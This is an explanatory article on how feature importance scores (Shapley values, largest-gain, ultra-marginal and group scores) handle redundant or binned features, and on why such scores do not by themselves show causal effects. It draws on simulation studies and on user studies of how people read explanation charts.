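A feature's unique contribution may be a small difference between two errors, so the accuracy of the model used to estimate it matters. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether tabular foundation models estimate unique contributions better than older methods. These pretrained models read the labelled rows of a new dataset and predict from them without further training. The study compared two of them with three boosted-tree programs and a penalised linear model, in 48 settings with 50 simulated datasets each. The datasets had 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or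 0.9 within pairs of features, and one of four forms of effect.

Some features had a correlated proxy with no effect of its own. Others came in redundant pairs, where the outcome depended on the average of the two. If the effect is linear and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the pair explains 0.95, but each feature's unique contribution is only 0.05.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen refitted the models without each feature in turn and compared the resulting feature ranking with the true one, excluding pure-noise features from the comparison. For curved effects, the average rank correlation was 0.81 to 0.82 with the foundation models and 0.74 to 0.78 with boosted trees. For outcomes made only of interactions, it was 0.73 to 0.75 with the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 with boosted trees. The differences between the two kinds of model were modest for linear and threshold effects.

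The foundation models did worse in one of the hardest cases, with interactions, 50 features, 1,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9. They correctly identified about 67% and 57% of the features with a unique contribution, compared with 75% for the average boosted-tree program. In other cases, the boosted trees may have been at a disadvantage because they kept the settings chosen for the full set of features when refitted on fewer. The study used only continuous features, so it did not test binned pairs. For those pairs, a better model would only bring the scores closer to 0.36 and 0.

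### Scoring the pair as a unit

Group importance gives X and B a single score, which measures how much age matters rather than how much each column adds. Removing both columns lowers the explained variance from 1.72 to 0.72, so the pair scores 1.00 and ranks above Z. This score includes the 0.64 that the separate unique contributions left out.

The same idea works for permutation importance if the analyst shuffles X and then recomputes B. A person assigned an age of 70 is also assigned the category for 70, so the two columns always match. In both functions, Z still scores 1.45 and the pair scores 2.00. The pair would also score 2.00 in any other function that makes the same predictions for real people.

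Recomputing B from X makes binning part of the model, so the model's only inputs are X and Z. Any score that needs only inputs and predictions can use this version of the model. Recomputing also works for columns that depend on several measurements. To score weight in a model that includes height and a BMI category, the analyst shuffles weight and recalculates the category from each person's own height. Shuffling weight and category together would pair a person's height with a category based on someone else's height. Recomputing does not fix other mismatches, such as an age of 70 paired with a 20-year-old's work history.

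An analyst who already has SHAP values can add each person's values for X and B before taking absolute values. For someone with X = 2.5, they add up to 2.50 in both functions, with either marginal or conditional SHAP. The average absolute value of these sums is 0.80, the same as for X in a model without B.

Adding up the Shapley values of related columns does not always give the same result as treating the columns as one feature from the start. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three independent yes-or-no features, where the outcome is "yes" if the first feature and at least one of the others are "yes". The Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15 bits of information. With three copies of the first feature added, the four identical columns score 0.15 each, while the other two features rise to 0.18 and rank first. The scores of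 the four columns add up to about 0.59, but treating them as one feature gives 0.65 again.

The analyst can also keep one feature from each cluster of related features, as in the breast-tumour example, but for X and B this works only if that feature is X. Liang and colleagues also mention combining the features in a cluster. Averaging may suit two measurements of the same quantity, but there is no reason to average a number with its own category. In a linear model, the average of X and B (coded as −1 and 1) explains 10% less than X alone.

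The ranking can depend on how features are grouped. Suppose the outcome also depends on a second, independent blood test that explains 0.36. Each blood test ranks below age on its own, but grouped as "laboratory tests" they score 1.08 and rank above it. When a program forms the groups from correlations, the ranking can likewise depend on the cut-off. An analyst can avoid this by grouping each measurement with the columns computed from it, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off or looking at the scores.

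### The largest gain a feature can bring

Catav and colleagues wanted a score for scientists who study a disease, not a particular model. If two genes carry the same information about the disease, they argue, both are important, even though a model needs only one. They require three properties:

- A feature's score is at least its unique contribution.
- Removing other features from the data never raises its score.
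- The score is the smallest that satisfies the other two requirements.

Only one score has all three properties. If we keep a feature and any subset of the others, and remove the rest from the data, the feature's score in this smaller dataset is at least what it adds to the subset. Removing features never raises a score, so the feature's score in the full data is at least as high. This is true of every subset, so the score is at least the largest gain the feature brings to any of them. The third property then makes it equal to that gain.

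In the running example, X and B each bring their largest gain when they enter alone, so they score 1.00 and 0.64.

| Score | X | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique contribution | 0.36 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Largest gain | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The largest-gain scores match what each feature explains alone, but not in every dataset. If the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch predicts anything alone, yet each has a large gain once the other is known. Adding a copy of a feature changes no existing score, because it creates no subset with new information. In the example with three yes-or-no features, the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 with or without the copies. But they add up to 1.25 bits, more than the 0.95 that the features carry together. In the running example the sum is 2.36 instead of 1.72, so these scores are not shares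 of a total.

Catav and colleagues tested the score on 571 breast-cancer patients, using 50 genes to predict each patient's subtype out of four. They checked whether genes known to be linked to breast cancer ranked near the top, where 1.00 is a perfect result. For the top three places, the largest gain scored 1.00, Shapley values 0.77 and unique contributions 0.30. Scoring each gene alone also gave 1.00, so the genes probably had few strong interactions and a much simpler method would have done nearly as well.

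They then added three copies of the top-ranked gene. The top of the largest-gain ranking did not change, but in the Shapley value ranking, the gene that had ranked third replaced the copied gene in first place.

### Removing shared information first

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, identify several weaknesses in using the largest gain as a score. An exact calculation needs a model for every subset of features, and their computer could handle only 19 features in one hour. The score also gives importance to useless features. When they repeated the breast-cancer test after shuffling the values of the 40 genes with no known link to the disease, all 40 still had a positive median score. One likely cause is that picking the largest of many noisy gains overestimates the true gain, as searching for the best cut-point does.

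Their alternative, ultra-marginal importance, first transforms the other features to remove anything that depends on the feature being scored, while keeping the rest of their information. The score is what the feature adds to this transformed set. Using linear regression to remove dependence, the method gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero and could process about 4,000 features in an hour. However, its scores varied much more between runs, with a typical spread of 42% of the median score, compared with 7% for the largest gain.

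Under ideal conditions, adding a function of the existing features, such as an exact copy or a binned version, does not change those features' ultra-marginal scores. It can change their largest gains, so a binned column can make another feature look important. Suppose X takes the values 1 to 4, B is "yes" when X is above 2, and Z is "yes" when X is even. The outcome is "yes" when exactly one of B and Z is "yes". With only X and Z in the data, Z's largest gain is zero, because Z predicts nothing alone and adds nothing to X. If the analyst adds B, Z's largest gain rises to the maximum, because adding Z to B makes the outcome fully predictable.

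In the running example, X scores 1.00 because nothing remains of B once its dependence on X is removed. B's score depends on how we remove the information about B from X. If we keep only each person's distance from the median, B shows which side of the median the person is on and adds 1.00, as much as X. If we instead keep each person's rank within their half, B adds about 0.66. Both transformations satisfy the definition, because each is independent of B and recovers X when combined with it.

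The method used to remove dependence between features can also affect X's score. Linear regression removes only straight-line dependence, so it leaves part of the information in B and lowers X's score to about 0.88. Janssen and colleagues tested only continuous features. They report that both of their removal methods failed to make the features independent in a hydrology dataset with more overlap.

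### Properties that cannot all hold

Some disagreement between these scores is unavoidable. Suppose one feature explains 1.00 and the analyst adds an exact copy. It seems reasonable to want identical features to have equal scores, the scores to sum to what the features explain together, and a copy to leave the original's score unchanged. The first two requirements give each feature 0.50, while the third keeps the original at 1.00. Shapley values violate the third requirement, and the largest gain violates the second. Scoring the two features as a unit avoids the conflict because it leaves only one score to assign.

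Zhu and Apley describe a related conflict. Suppose two features each have a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. Their effects mostly cancel, so the predictions have a variance of only 0.20. Each feature scores 0.10 if the scores must sum to this variance, but 1.00 if each score should reflect the feature's own term. Zhu and Apley usually prefer the second kind of score, particularly if the two features might vary separately in future.

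Global and local scores can conflict too. Harel and colleagues prove that the largest gain cannot always satisfy two natural requirements at once: that the global value of a set of features is its average value over individuals, and that a feature's global score is the average of its local scores. Suppose that for half of the people, a feature adds 1 alone and 0 after another feature, and for the rest it adds 0 alone and 1 after the other feature. Each person's largest gain is 1, so the average local score is 1. In the population as a whole, the feature adds 0.5 in either case, so its global score is 0.5.

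### Keeping the redundant column out of the model

The simplest solution is to delete B before training and keep X continuous. X then ranks first, as in the first section's table, and the analyst does not have to decide how to split credit between two versions of age.

If a linear model needs to follow a curve, a spline can replace the age groups. Software stores a spline as several columns, all computed from X, so their separate scores have the same problem as those of X and B. The analyst should score the whole curve, either by removing all the spline columns together and refitting the model or by calculating the variance of the fitted curve.

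Sometimes a linear model needs both the variable and its binned version, for example when doctors start treatment at a cut-off and the outcome jumps there. The binned version should then stay in the model, and the pair should get one score. In the earlier example with a jump of 1 at the median, that score is 2.05, the variance of the combined term X + 0.5S.

For readers who think in age groups, the analyst can train the model on exact ages and then report the average prediction in each range. Someone who prefers different ranges can recalculate the averages without changing the model or its importance scores.

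## When readers take importance for causation

People who want to change an outcome often start at the top of an importance chart. If blood pressure ranks first in a model of stroke, lowering it looks like the best way to prevent strokes. That may be true, but the ranking doesn't establish it. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, define the causal kind of importance as how much the outcome would change if someone altered the feature and held the others fixed. None of the scores in the earlier sections measures that change in the outcome. To infer it from a high score, a reader has to assume that:

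- the score describes how the model's output responds to the feature
- the model predicts the outcome well
- the model uses the feature because the feature affects the outcome
- someone can change the feature
- a larger score means a larger effect

### Where the inference breaks down

A feature's score can be correct without showing how the prediction would respond if the feature changed. A negative SHAP value, for example, doesn't mean that raising the feature would help. Suppose higher predictions are better, the model is −X², so both extremes are bad, and the average prediction is −1. Someone at X = 2 has a prediction of −4 and a SHAP value of −3, but raising X to 2.5 would worsen the prediction to −6.25.

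Accuracy is the easiest assumption to check, because the analyst can test the model on new people. But *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly accurate model and a perfect explanation of it are not enough to show how the world works. Checking accuracy compares the predictions with the outcomes, and checking the explanation compares it with the model, so neither check tests whether the model works the way the world does.

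A model may use a feature because it is an effect of the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who estimates from grades how many hours students studied. Grades predict the hours well, but giving a student extra points would not change how long they studied. A model may also use a feature because it shares a cause with the outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the textbook case of ice cream sales and drownings in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. Raising the sales figure in a model raises the predicted number of drownings, although selling more ice cream does not cause drownings.

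A feature can have nonzero importance even if it is unrelated to the outcome on its own. *cc-Shapley* (2026) opens with a case in which an outcome Y and an unrelated variable C both affect a third variable, G. Suppose G is a laboratory reading equal to the severity of a disease plus contamination of the sample, each with variance 1. The reading alone explains 0.50 of the variance in severity, and contamination alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because the reading minus the contamination equals the severity. The Shapley values are therefore 0.75 for the reading and 0.25 for the contamination. Reducing contamination would make the reading more accurate but would not change the severity of the disease.

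Even when a feature causes the outcome, its score may not match the size of its effect. In the running example, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 for everyone, but the SHAP value of X is 2.5 for one person and 0.1 for another. Global scores also depend on how much a feature varies among the people studied. If the standard deviation of X were half as large among a clinic's patients, the variance explained by X would fall from 1.00 to 0.25, far below Z's 0.72, even though changing X would have the same effect as before.

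### A simulation in which the true effects are known

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company that wants to know why customers renew their subscriptions. They wrote the rules that generate the data, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained XGBoost on eight features of the simulated customers and computed SHAP values. The discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported ranked highest.

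| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None from reporting; meeting bugs lowers renewal | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff offer more to less interested customers |
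| Sales calls | Small increase | Larger increase | Another feature takes part of the credit |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Similar increase | No difference, as the economy is independent of the other features |

Most managers would be suspicious of the result for bugs, because acting on it would mean adding bugs to the product. The advertising result is more dangerous because it sounds sensible. A company could raise its advertising budget and find out only later that renewals had not changed.

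The simulation's code shows why a useless feature ranked so high. Advertising spending equals monthly usage multiplied by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, plus 1 if the last upgrade was less than two time units ago, and another 1 if it was less than one. Because usage is a fraction below 1, the whole-number part of spending is a binned version of the time since the last upgrade, with three categories, and the rest is almost a copy of usage. Both usage and upgrades affect renewal.

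The three upgrade categories are coarse, with 90% of customers in a single category. They still keep about 80% of the variance in the upgrade's effect, on the scale where the simulation adds up its terms, because that effect is concentrated among customers who upgraded recently. The model can therefore get most of the information in the two columns from just one. Dillon and colleagues explain that XGBoost favours simple models, which helps prediction but misleads anyone deciding what to change.

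They then used double machine learning, a method for estimating effects from data that nobody randomised:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the other features.
2. Train another to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of spending that the first model missed predicts the part of renewal that the second missed.

If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than their other features predicted should have renewed more often than expected. The method found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85).

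The same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect for the discount. A customer's need for the product influences both the discount and the renewal, and the company had no record of that need. Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment for such cases, or a policy that happens to come close to one.

Double machine learning also needs the feature to vary in ways that the other features can't predict. In the simulation, the random multiplier provides this variation. The variation is missing when an analyst estimates the effect of a category B while adjusting for X, the number it was binned from, because a good model predicts B perfectly from X. The last step then has no variation in B to use, and any effect the software reports comes from errors in the model that predicts B.

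### Three false conclusions about a binned pair

In the following examples, X is blood pressure, which a doctor can lower, and X and Z cause the illness, Y, according to the formula Y = X + 0.85Z + noise.

A reader may wrongly conclude that the category matters and the number does not. The second function from the earlier sections makes this mistake easy because it uses the category to represent part of the effect of X, and it gives B a permutation importance of 1.27, against 0.73 for X. Its category term drops by 1.60 when a patient moves from the upper half to the lower. But lowering a patient's X from 0.1 to −0.1 reduces the illness by only 0.2, while lowering another patient's X from 2.5 to 1.5 reduces it by 1.0 without changing the category. A programme that counts how many patients cross the line would favour treating the patient at 0.1.

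Ordinary regression can suggest a threshold too, if the true effect is a curve. Suppose the outcome is each person's percentile rank in X, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It rises smoothly with X and flattens at both ends. A linear regression on X and B estimates a jump of 0.27 at the median, because adding a step helps a straight line follow the curve. Someone who reads the coefficient of B as an effect would wrongly conclude that there is a threshold at the median.

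Readers may also wrongly conclude that a variable hardly matters when its credit is split between its two versions. With B in the data, the Shapley value of X is 0.68 and its unique contribution is 0.36, both below Z's 0.72. Based on these figures, a health department with money for one programme would choose Z. But lowering Z by one unit reduces the illness by 0.85, compared with 1.00 for X, so the department would give up 15% of the possible benefit at equal cost.

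Adjusting for the category B can hide the entire effect of X. Suppose illness rises by 2 at the median of X and is otherwise unaffected by X. People in the same half then have the same expected illness whatever their X, so an analyst who estimates the effect of X while holding B fixed will get zero. Yet lowering a patient's blood pressure past the median would reduce the illness by 2.

The sales calls in the retention simulation lose credit in a similar way. A call leads to further interactions with the customer, and XGBoost credited those interactions with much of the calls' effect. In the code, each call adds 0.005 to the renewal formula directly, about an eighth of its total effect. It adds another 0.015 through the extra interaction and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the estimate came closer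 to the true effect. They advise adjusting for a feature that influences the one under study and dropping a feature that results from it. When the analyst can't tell which applies, they think adjusting is usually safer. With a binned pair, the analyst knows that B results from X, having computed it from X, and should drop B.

The last false conclusion is that another variable affects the outcome, when it has only picked up information that binning removed. The blood marker W from the earlier section had a coefficient of 0.22 once B replaced X, though it had no effect on the illness. A reader might expect a drug that lowered W by one unit to reduce the illness by 0.22, but the drug would not reduce it at all. Double machine learning would not correct this error if the analyst adjusted for B, because the part of W that B doesn't explain does predict the part of the illness that B doesn't explain.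 By contrast, the method found no effect of advertising spending because the company had exact figures for usage and upgrades. If the company had recorded usage only as high or low, advertising would probably have looked effective again.

### Whether a category can have an effect of its own

To find the category's own effect, you would have to change the category without changing the number, which is usually impossible. For example, if the limit is 140, a patient with a blood pressure of 150 can move below it only by lowering their blood pressure.

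The question is hard even to state in a standard causal model, which treats each variable as something that an outside action could set separately. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) illustrates the problem with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, but a standard model would let someone set all three to values that don't add up. The paper extends the theory with constraints that rule out such settings, which also requires a new definition of an intervention. The rule that B must match X is the same sort of constraint.

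We can change a patient's category by changing the number, but the result depends on how far the number moves. If every patient in the upper half moves to just below the median, the illness falls by 0.80 on average. If each instead takes on the X of a random patient in the lower half, it falls by 1.60. Both changes move the same patients from "high" to "low", so "the effect of being high" has no single value.

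Medical researchers once ran into this ambiguity with total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that trials of different diets disagreed about whether raising total cholesterol increased or reduced heart disease. LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so the result depended on which one the diet raised. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a similar example in which no valid causal model links total cholesterol to heart disease. The two are correlated, so a model needs an arrow between them, but neither direction correctly predicts the effects of the interventions considered.

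A category can have an effect when people act on it. If doctors prescribe a drug to everyone whose blood pressure is above a cut-off, they could also prescribe it to someone below the cut-off without first changing that person's blood pressure. A health authority could also move the cut-off, which would change the category and treatment of everyone between the old and new cut-offs while their readings stayed the same. Dillon and colleagues mention a commercial example where customers qualify for a programme once their revenue passes $5,000 a month.

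Regression discontinuity can test for such an effect near the cut-off. In the earlier example of a treatment rule, doctors treat everyone above the median of X, and treatment lowers Y by 1. The table gives the difference in average illness between treated and untreated patients for narrower and narrower groups.

| Patients compared | Treated minus untreated |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.60 |
| X within 0.5 of the cut-off | −0.51 |
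| X within 0.1 of the cut-off | −0.90 |
| True effect of treatment | −1.00 |

The comparison of everyone makes the drug appear harmful because doctors give it to sicker people. Near the cut-off, the two groups are almost equally ill, so the difference in their outcomes approaches the drug's true effect. Researchers usually fit a separate line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off, which removes most of the remaining difference in X. If nobody acts on the cut-off and the risk is smooth, the gap shrinks to zero. The method can thus show that the threshold in the percentile example is false, if enough people lie close to it.

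The gap at the cut-off includes the effects of everything that changes there. A patient who crosses it may get a drug, more frequent appointments and an alarming letter, and the gap measures only their combined effect. The estimate also applies only to patients near the cut-off. It is not valid if people can control which side a patient falls on, for instance if a doctor rounds a reading up so that the patient qualifies.

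It can be dangerous to mistake the benefit of a treatment rule for a property of the patients. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, it might have withdrawn that care. Similarly, when doctors treat everyone above a cut-off, the upper category can look protective because of the treatment.

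### How people read explanations

Few studies have tested whether importance scores, as opposed to other kinds of explanation, change what people believe about causes. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. In 2019, the researchers interviewed 32 adults around Vancouver, none with technical knowledge of AI, about mock-up explanations for tasks such as predicting house prices and diabetes risk. Participants found bar charts of feature importance easy to understand. Some assumed the bars showed causes, mostly when thinking about how to improve the predicted outcome.

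One participant saw body weight ranked above exercise and decided to change what she ate instead of going to the gym every day. Another liked the chart because "you could target the biggest factors". A third would have focused on blood sugar rather than calories because blood sugar had the larger bar. Exercise affects weight and eating affects blood sugar, so in both cases the lower-ranked feature may work through the higher-ranked one, as sales calls work through interactions. Jin and colleagues don't say how many people made this mistake. The charts were invented, so the interviews show how people reason from a ranking but not how often it leads them to a bad decision.

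In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran controlled experiments with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered a prediction. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI, another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000, and a third also received an explanation for each of nine features. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

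Participants rated how well each feature predicted a high salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it. The explanations made people more willing to recommend acquiring the features than the prediction alone did (p < 0.001), but didn't significantly change how well they thought the features predicted salary. This suggests the explanations specifically changed beliefs about causes. Recommendations for education and choice of sector did not rise significantly, probably because people already thought those affected pay. The effect was small overall, and a sentence that begins "If Tom had owned" suggests an action more directly than a bar on a chart does.

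In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants also read a note that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations. Among people who received explanations, the note lowered willingness to recommend action (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. This is reasonable evidence that a short warning beside a chart would help, and it takes little effort to add.

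Adding more charts may not help. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning and were shown explanations of a credit-limit decision, including a SHAP chart. All nine could say which features had contributed most, but four also thought a feature's contribution showed how the prediction would change if the feature increased. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low. This is a mistake about the model's output, and readers can make it before they draw any conclusions about real effects.

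Xuan and colleagues then showed the participants several kinds of explanation at once, one of which contained the right answer. Many kept their original interpretation and either treated the other charts as confirmation or ignored the ones that conflicted with it. A chatbot that supplied the right chart on request did not reliably help either. A chatbot that first told users why their current chart could not answer their question, and then showed one that could, worked better. In an online study of 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Together with the effect of Tešić and Hahn's note, this suggests that readers need to hear which conclusion is wrong.

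Categories may be easier to understand than numbers, which makes mistakes about them more tempting. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. The app used three continuous features (weight, units of alcohol and drinking time) and two categorical ones (sex and whether the stomach was full or empty). After 40 practice cases with feedback, people improved on the categorical features in 40 new cases, but not on the continuous ones.

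Both categorical features had only two values to begin with, so the study did not test binned versions. But accuracy was also higher for units of alcohol, which took few values in the test cases, than for weight or time, which took many. The number of values may therefore matter more than the type of feature, and binning might make a chart easier to follow. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may better understand advice to move a credit score from bad to good than from 3.4 to 4.6. The simpler advice omits how far the score has to move, which someone needs to know to judge whether the change is worth the effort.

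Researchers also draw unsupported conclusions. Ragodos and colleagues reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. Typical claims were that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, or that one feature matters more than another. One paper said that its SHAP results revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

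Ragodos and colleagues checked for conclusions about marginal effects, meaning how the outcome varies with a feature in the data. They note that these need not be causal, so the 42% is not a count of causal claims. A paper can be wrong about a marginal effect even if it makes no causal claim. In their simulations, SHAP and LIME often gave the wrong sign or order, even when the true relationship was linear, the features were independent and the model was accurate.

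SHAP's wrong signs follow partly from its definition. In the running example, everyone with a below-average X has a negative SHAP value for it, although Y rises with X throughout. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. For people at 2.5 and 0.1, this gives 2.5/2.5 and 0.1/0.1, which both equal the true slope of 1. With a binned pair, the correction can fail badly. In the second function, marginal SHAP gives X a value of −0.70 for the person at 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 gives a slope of −7. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to form hypotheses and then test them with other methods, which is sensible with or without binning.

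### When a causal reading is justified

Under some conditions, a predictive model does reveal effects on the outcome. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, a common chart made by setting one feature to the same value for everyone, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other values. They point out that its formula is identical to one that statisticians use to estimate causal effects:

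average Y if everyone had X = x  =  average, over the other features C, of the expected Y given X = x and C

The left side describes an intervention, while the right side uses only ordinary data. They are equal if the model predicts well and the features in C meet the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that, in the diagram of causes, no feature in C is an effect of X and the features together block every path that links X to Y through a common cause. Judging whether the back-door criterion is met takes knowledge of the subject, because a plot looks the same either way.

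Zhao and Hastie apply this to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those features account for all the common causes. With three kinds of model, prices hardly changed with pollution until it reached a high level, and then fell. The fall may come from residual confounding, so they don't claim it is causal and leave the question to further research.

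A binned pair can violate each part of the criterion. If X is the feature under study and B is among the other features, C includes B, which results from X. In the second function, the partial dependence plot for X then falls from 0.70 to −0.70 as X goes from −0.1 to 0.1, although the predictions for real people rise from −0.1 to 0.1. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) describes a version of the plot in which changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it. With B recomputed from X, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1. If W is the feature under study and B replaces X, the other features no longer block the path through X. The plot for W then has a slope of 0.22 when it should be flat.

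Cheng and colleagues set out conditions under which changing a feature in the model changes the average prediction if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model has to reproduce the true probabilities exactly, the features must not include effects of the outcome, and nothing relevant may be missing. Every independence in the data must also follow from the causal diagram. The result is useful for separate measurements, but it can't cover B, because the two functions from the earlier sections fit the true probabilities equally well and only one of them responds to B.

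Cheng and colleagues accept a proxy as a suitable substitute for an unmeasured cause. A proxy may be adequate for judging whether a model is plausible, but it is not adequate for choosing an intervention, as the bug reports in the retention simulation show.

Causal Shapley values build causal knowledge into the score. They fill in the absent features with the values they would take if someone set the known ones. Setting X changes B, but not the reverse. For the person with X = 2.5, the method credits X with the full 2.50 and B with nothing under the model X + 0.85Z, which seems right. Under the second function, it credits X with 2.10 and B with 0.40, because overwriting the category changes that function's output. The method also assumes that someone could set B separately from X, which is again impossible unless B means the entry in a database.

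These values still explain the prediction, not the outcome. In the retention simulation, XGBoost predicts more renewals when the advertising figure rises, so advertising would receive credit even if the analyst had the complete causal diagram. *cc-Shapley* also uses a causal diagram to correct the scores, and argues that nobody can interpret them unambiguously without causal knowledge. An analyst who already has a trustworthy diagram could use it to estimate the effect on the outcome directly.

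Janzing and colleagues avoid these difficulties by making a narrower claim, that a model's inputs cause its output and marginal SHAP measures that influence. Sometimes the output itself matters. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, an applicant who changes an input can change the decision, even if that input has nothing to do with repaying debts.
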